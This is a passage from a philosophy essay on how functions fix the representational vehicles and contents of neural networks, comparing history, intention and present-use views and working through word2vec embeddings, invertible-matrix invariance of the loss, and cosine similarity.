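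On the history view, units with the same weights can have different functions. After its sign flips, the faulty classifier has weights of 1 and 1 and labels carpets as animals. Suppose one engineer copies it without noticing the fault. Another trains a student network to reproduce the faulty unit's activations, and the student also ends up with weights of 1 and 1. A third gets the same weights by tossing coins. On the history view, the copied unit is supposed to separate fur from woven things and is malfunctioning, the student's unit is doing what training favoured, and the unit produced by coin tosses has no function. A history theorist might say that the student inherits the teacher's purpose, as someone can learn about uranium from a teacher who is mistaken about it. But training rewarded the student for repeating the mistake, so the purpose would have to come from the teacher's history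 or from what the engineer who trained the student wanted.

If all three engineers want to recognise animals, deployment gives the three classifiers the same function, and each of them fails on carpets. Treating all three as failing is more useful to whoever has to repair them. But the history view explains why the student cannot be expected to improve with more training on the same teacher.

The table gives each view's most natural verdict. "Present use" covers both deployment functions and what a part now contributes.

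| Case | Designers' or makers' intentions | Selection or training history | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog's signal | No function | Registering food (Millikan) or small, dark, moving things (Neander) | Registering whatever now helps the frog survive |
| Seedless grape | Being easy and pleasant to eat | Spreading seeds in wild ancestors; pleasing people under cultivation | Being easy and pleasant to eat |
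| Feng shui mirror | Deflecting qi | Some effect that earlier mirrors had, such as reassurance | Deflecting qi for the whole mirror, but no part contributes |
| Cells in Thompson's circuit | Computing logic, for the chip's makers | The effects that helped to distinguish the tones | Helping to distinguish the tones |
| CoinRun agent | Getting the coin | Getting the coin if the reward rule decides; otherwise unclear | Depends on the user's task |
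| Text predictor that answers questions | Predicting text, for those who trained it | Predicting text | Answering questions |
| Lucky duplicate of a network | No function | No function | Whatever people use it for |
| Copy of the faulty classifier | Recognising animals | Separating fur from woven things, so carpets are errors | Recognising animals |
| Student of the faulty classifier | Recognising animals | Matching the teacher, so its response to carpets is correct | Recognising animals |

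## How the choice of function affects what counts as a vehicle: word embeddings

In the cases above, the views mostly differed about the function of the same thing, such as a frog's signal or a hidden unit. But the choice of function can also change what the vehicles are. Word2vec, a program from 2013, is a simple example. It reads a large amount of text and gives each word a list of numbers, called a word embedding.

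### How word2vec learns

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the version discussed here, skip-gram with negative sampling. The program pairs each word in a text with the words near it, which are its contexts. Every word has a word vector v, used when it is the central word, and a context vector u, used when it appears near another word. The program estimates the probability that a pair came from the text as σ(u·v), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and larger products give probabilities closer to 1.

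For each true pair, the program also draws a few random words to serve as false contexts, the negative samples. The loss is

E = −log σ(u·v) − Σ log σ(−uᵢ·v)

where u belongs to the true context and each uᵢ to a false one. The first term is small when the true pair gets a high probability, and the others are small when the false pairs get low ones. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, show why the false pairs are necessary. Without them, the program could get an almost perfect score by giving every word the same vector and making every dot product about 40.

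*word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (Rong, 2014) derives the rule for changing the vectors. Suppose the word vector is (0.5, 0), the vector of a true context is (0.4, 0.2), the learning rate is 1, and we leave out the negative samples. The dot product is 0.2, so the estimated probability is about 0.55. The target is 1, so the program adds 0.45 times the context vector to the word vector, which becomes about (0.68, 0.09). It also adds 0.45 times the old word vector to the context vector, which becomes about (0.63, 0.2). The estimate for this pair is now 0.61. For a false pair, the program would subtract.

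As Rong explains, word2vec simply copies the input word's row of weights to the hidden units. An embedding is therefore both a set of weights and an activation pattern. This makes word2vec an easy case for the view that training fixes function, because training acts directly on the candidate vehicles.

After training, people usually keep the word vectors, discard the context vectors, and compare words by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. To complete "Germany is to Berlin as France is to …", Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "Germany" from the vector for "Berlin", added the vector for "France", and searched for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. With 300 numbers per word, the best versions got about 61% of such analogies right. Yet the training loss contains no comparison between two word vectors. To explain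 why the method works, Goldberg and Levy could offer only the rough intuition that words with many contexts in common should end up with similar vectors.

### Mallory's analysis

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (*Mind & Language*) applies a consumer-based theory to embeddings of this kind. On such a theory, a representation's content depends on what must be true for the process that uses it to succeed. In word2vec, the obvious consumer is the step that multiplies a word vector by context vectors. This step succeeds when it gives high probabilities to the contexts in which the word appears. Mallory therefore holds that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. The embedding of "tea" would then be about the contexts in which people write "tea", not about the drink.

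Mikolov and colleagues had suggested something similar to explain why adding vectors often gives sensible results. The sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" gives high scores to contexts that are likely for both words, so the sum is similar to the vector for "Volga River".

Mallory also argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. A honeybee's dance, for instance, indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. Similarly, the vector for "tea" records the word's usual contexts and makes the next step give those contexts high scores.

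The content of an embedding also differs from the contents of its features, which are vehicles within the embedding. The whole vector for "tea" is about the contexts in which that word appears. A direction that "tea" shares with "coffee" and "juice" might be about something common to the contexts of all three words, such as verbs for drinking.

Finally, Mallory claims that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, in which changes to the representation correspond systematically to changes in what it represents. When a bee dances at a different angle, for instance, the dance indicates nectar in a different direction. According to Mallory, transformations between embeddings also correspond to transformations of their contents. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris".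 This corresponds to a change from the contexts of "Madrid" to those of "Paris".

But a list of 300 numbers can vary in many ways, some of which may not matter. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those that affect the operations using it. A bee's dance, for instance, might vary in loudness without other bees responding. To find out which variations in an embedding matter, we have to know which operations to consider, and word2vec's vectors take part in different operations during and after training.

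### The same loss with different angles

The loss depends on the vectors only through the dot products of word vectors with context vectors. A matrix can stretch, rotate or shear every vector in a set in the same way, and it is invertible if another matrix can undo the change. If we apply an invertible matrix A to every word vector and its inverse transpose, A⁻ᵀ, to every context vector, each dot product stays the same:

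(A⁻ᵀu)·(Av) = uᵀA⁻¹Av = u·v

Suppose A doubles the first number in each word vector. Its inverse transpose then halves the first number in each context vector, so a context vector of (1, 1) for "hot" becomes (0.5, 1).

| Word | Vector before | Vector after | Product with "hot", before and after | Angle from "coffee" before | Angle from "coffee" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | 3, 3 | – | – |
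| tea | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2, 2 | 27° | 45° |
| cup | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 3, 3 | 37° | 31° |

The program's predictions have not changed at all, but the word closest in direction to "coffee" used to be "tea" and is now "cup".

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that this freedom exists in word2vec and several similar methods. But cosine similarity stays the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. With 300 numbers per word, there are therefore 45,149 independent ways to change the angles between word vectors without changing the loss.

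Carrington and colleagues also measured how much this can matter, using 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The cosine similarities of a standard set of word2vec vectors had a correlation of 0.700 with the ratings. When they multiplied each of the 300 coordinates by its own factor, chosen to improve the correlation, it rose to 0.797. This shows that vectors can be equally good by the standard of training and still differ considerably when people use them for comparisons. It is not good evidence that the new vectors would do better on other words, because they fitted 300 factors to 353 pairs.

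If training confers the function, then the angle between two word vectors has no special status. No single coordinate does either, because rotating all the vectors changes every coordinate without changing the loss. In practice, each training run also starts from random numbers and ends with the vectors in a different orientation, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) points out.

Every such matrix still preserves much of the structure. Words with the same vector continue to share one, and sums and differences are preserved because A(x − y + z) = Ax − Ay + Az. The shift from "Spain" to "France" therefore remains available as a transformation, and Mallory's claim about iconic representation does not depend on angles. Directions can also remain vehicles if we treat the vector a concept adds and the weights that read it as a pair, since A transforms the first and A⁻ᵀ the second. But we can't infer that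 two concepts are related from the closeness of their directions.

If search by cosine similarity confers the function, the angles between word vectors do matter. Applying the matrix in the example would damage a search engine meant to offer "tea" to people who look up "coffee". The lengths of the vectors would not matter, and neither would the context vectors, which the engine doesn't have. Single coordinates would still have no special standing. The angles matter much less if engineers instead train a second network that takes the embeddings as its input and begins with weighted sums, because its first layer of weights can compensate for any invertible matrix.

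The designers' intentions support treating search as the function. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that the model was "only concerned with learning high-quality vector representations", and they judged quality partly by analogies that they solved with cosine similarity. They treated predicting contexts as a means of learning good vectors. Because the engineers had definite intentions about the vectors, Hurshman's argument does not apply to the vectors themselves, though it does apply to their individual coordinates.

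The choice of function also affects which states count as errors. In one of Mikolov and colleagues' models, the closest phrase to "Vasco de Gama" was "Lingsugur", a town in India. This is a mistake if the vectors are for finding related phrases, but it may not be one if they are for predicting contexts, because both vectors might predict their contexts well.

The choice of function also affects whether two sets of embeddings contain the same vehicles. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) compares sets by how much the probabilities they give to all pairs of words differ. The two versions in the table are identical by this measure but different by Laakso and Cottrell's, which compares the distances between points.

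Something similar can happen in image classifiers. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer of two trained networks and adjusted the output weights to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. Of the images on either the old or the new list, an average of 72% were on both. Cain recommends that researchers rely on quantities that such transformations don't change, or choose a set of coordinates explicitly. Where a ReLU acts on each unit separately, most such matrices would change what the layer does, so single units there are better candidates for vehicles than single coordinates in word2vec.

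### Whether training favours some solutions

The matrix argument is based only on the loss, but gradient descent is not equally likely to produce all vectors with the same loss. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee 2018) proves a result that applies to layers like word2vec's, which have no non-linear function between the two sets of weights. If V has the word vectors as its rows and U has the context vectors, then VᵀV − UᵀU stays constant if the training steps are infinitely small. Larger steps change it somewhat. In the worked update, the difference between the squares of the two first numbers fell from 0.09 to about 0.07, but with a learning rate of 0.01 it would hardly have changed.

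If all the vectors start close to zero, VᵀV and UᵀU therefore remain nearly equal. The matrix in the table would upset this balance, because it multiplies the square of each word vector's first number by four and divides the square of each context vector's first number by four. In general, only rotations and reflections preserve the balance, and these don't change angles. So training can favour particular angles even when other angles would give the same loss.

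Engineers can also build such a preference into the objective. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found that one common objective for simple recommendation models allows the vectors to be rescaled so that every product is similar only to itself. Another objective penalises the sizes of the two sets of vectors separately, which makes the solution unique apart from rotations. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) replies that cosine similarity is meaningful when engineers keep the vectors at length 1 during training, as they do with CLIP. The objective then depends directly on the angles between vectors, although in CLIP these are angles between a picture and a caption, not between two captions.

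This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the angles in word2vec are an accident, but it doesn't yet show that they have a function. Like the heart's thumping, the balance between word and context vectors is a by-product. It results from how gradient descent updates the vectors, and training didn't preserve the angles for their effect on the predictions.

A supporter of the reply could point out that relations between word vectors have effects during training. When the program learns that "hot" is a context of "coffee", it adds a multiple of the vector for "coffee" to the context vector for "hot". This changes the score of every other word with "hot" by an amount proportional to that word's dot product with "coffee". Before we apply the matrix, the dot product with "coffee" is 4 for both "tea" and "cup", so both scores change equally. Afterwards it is still 4 for "tea" but 10 for "cup".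 How learning about one word affects the others therefore depends on the geometry. However, each step of gradient descent reduces the current loss, and does not select vectors for how well later learning will carry over between words.

Selection by people is a better source of function for the angles. Mikolov and colleagues tried several ways of drawing the negative samples and preferred the one that did best on their tasks. It draws words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power of 3/4. Some of those tasks used cosine similarity, which depends on the angles. Carrington and colleagues add that anyone who trains embeddings several times and keeps the set with the best score is in effect searching among equally good solutions to the training problem. If the history that fixes function includes these choices, the angles were selected by developers comparing versions rather than by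 gradient descent.

### Functions and their bearers

In this example, the choice of function determined the vehicles. But a function must belong to something, so we seem to need to know which state we mean before we can say that training selected it or that search uses it. If we pick out vehicles by their function and then assign that function to them, our reasoning is circular. Nanay found a similar circularity in historical accounts of what hearts are for.

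Part of the circularity disappears because a state can exist before it is a vehicle. Similarly, a club's treasurer existed before being appointed, and we could have identified them without mentioning money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what gives a state any content at all from what gives it one content rather than another. A function may be needed to explain both, but it doesn't create the state. An activation pattern, a direction or an angle has the function, and becomes a vehicle by having it.

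In practice, we still have to choose among many overlapping candidates. One approach starts with the function of the whole system. We can say that word2vec is for predicting contexts, or that a search engine is for finding related words, without mentioning any internal part. We then ask which internal changes leave the whole system working exactly as well, and look for vehicles among what those changes preserve. The matrix argument followed this approach without assuming in advance that coordinates, angles or anything else were vehicles.

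The method needs a limit on which changes to consider. If we could relabel the vectors in any way and rewrite the later steps to match, hardly anything would stay the same. Sutter and colleagues' theorem raises this problem for networks in general. Word2vec has a natural limit because the program multiplies vectors together, and only linear changes let it keep doing so. For deeper networks, we could similarly keep the architecture's operations fixed. Even then, the method is better at excluding candidates than at choosing between those that remain. For example, the scores that "tea" gets with every context contain the same information as its vector together with the context vectors, and the method gives no reason to prefer either description.

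Another way to avoid the circularity is to find candidate vehicles by a method that does not mention function, such as clustering, and then ask which of them training selected or a later process uses. This works only if the method does not presuppose the answer. Clustering methods usually rely on distances, and how much distances matter in word2vec is part of the dispute. A researcher who clustered the words in the table by angle would group "coffee" with "tea" before the change and with "cup" after it.

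We could also accept some circularity and revise both answers together. Anatomists could locate the heart by its position and shape before they knew what it was for. Once they knew that it pumped blood, they had a reason to treat its valves as parts of the pump. A researcher can likewise start with a rough candidate, find out what it contributes, and redraw its boundaries. But different starting points may lead to different results. With word2vec, someone who starts from dot products will probably settle on prediction as the function, and someone who starts from angles will probably settle on search. Both pairings are consistent, so we need independent reasons to think that one of these functions, rather than the other, fixes content.
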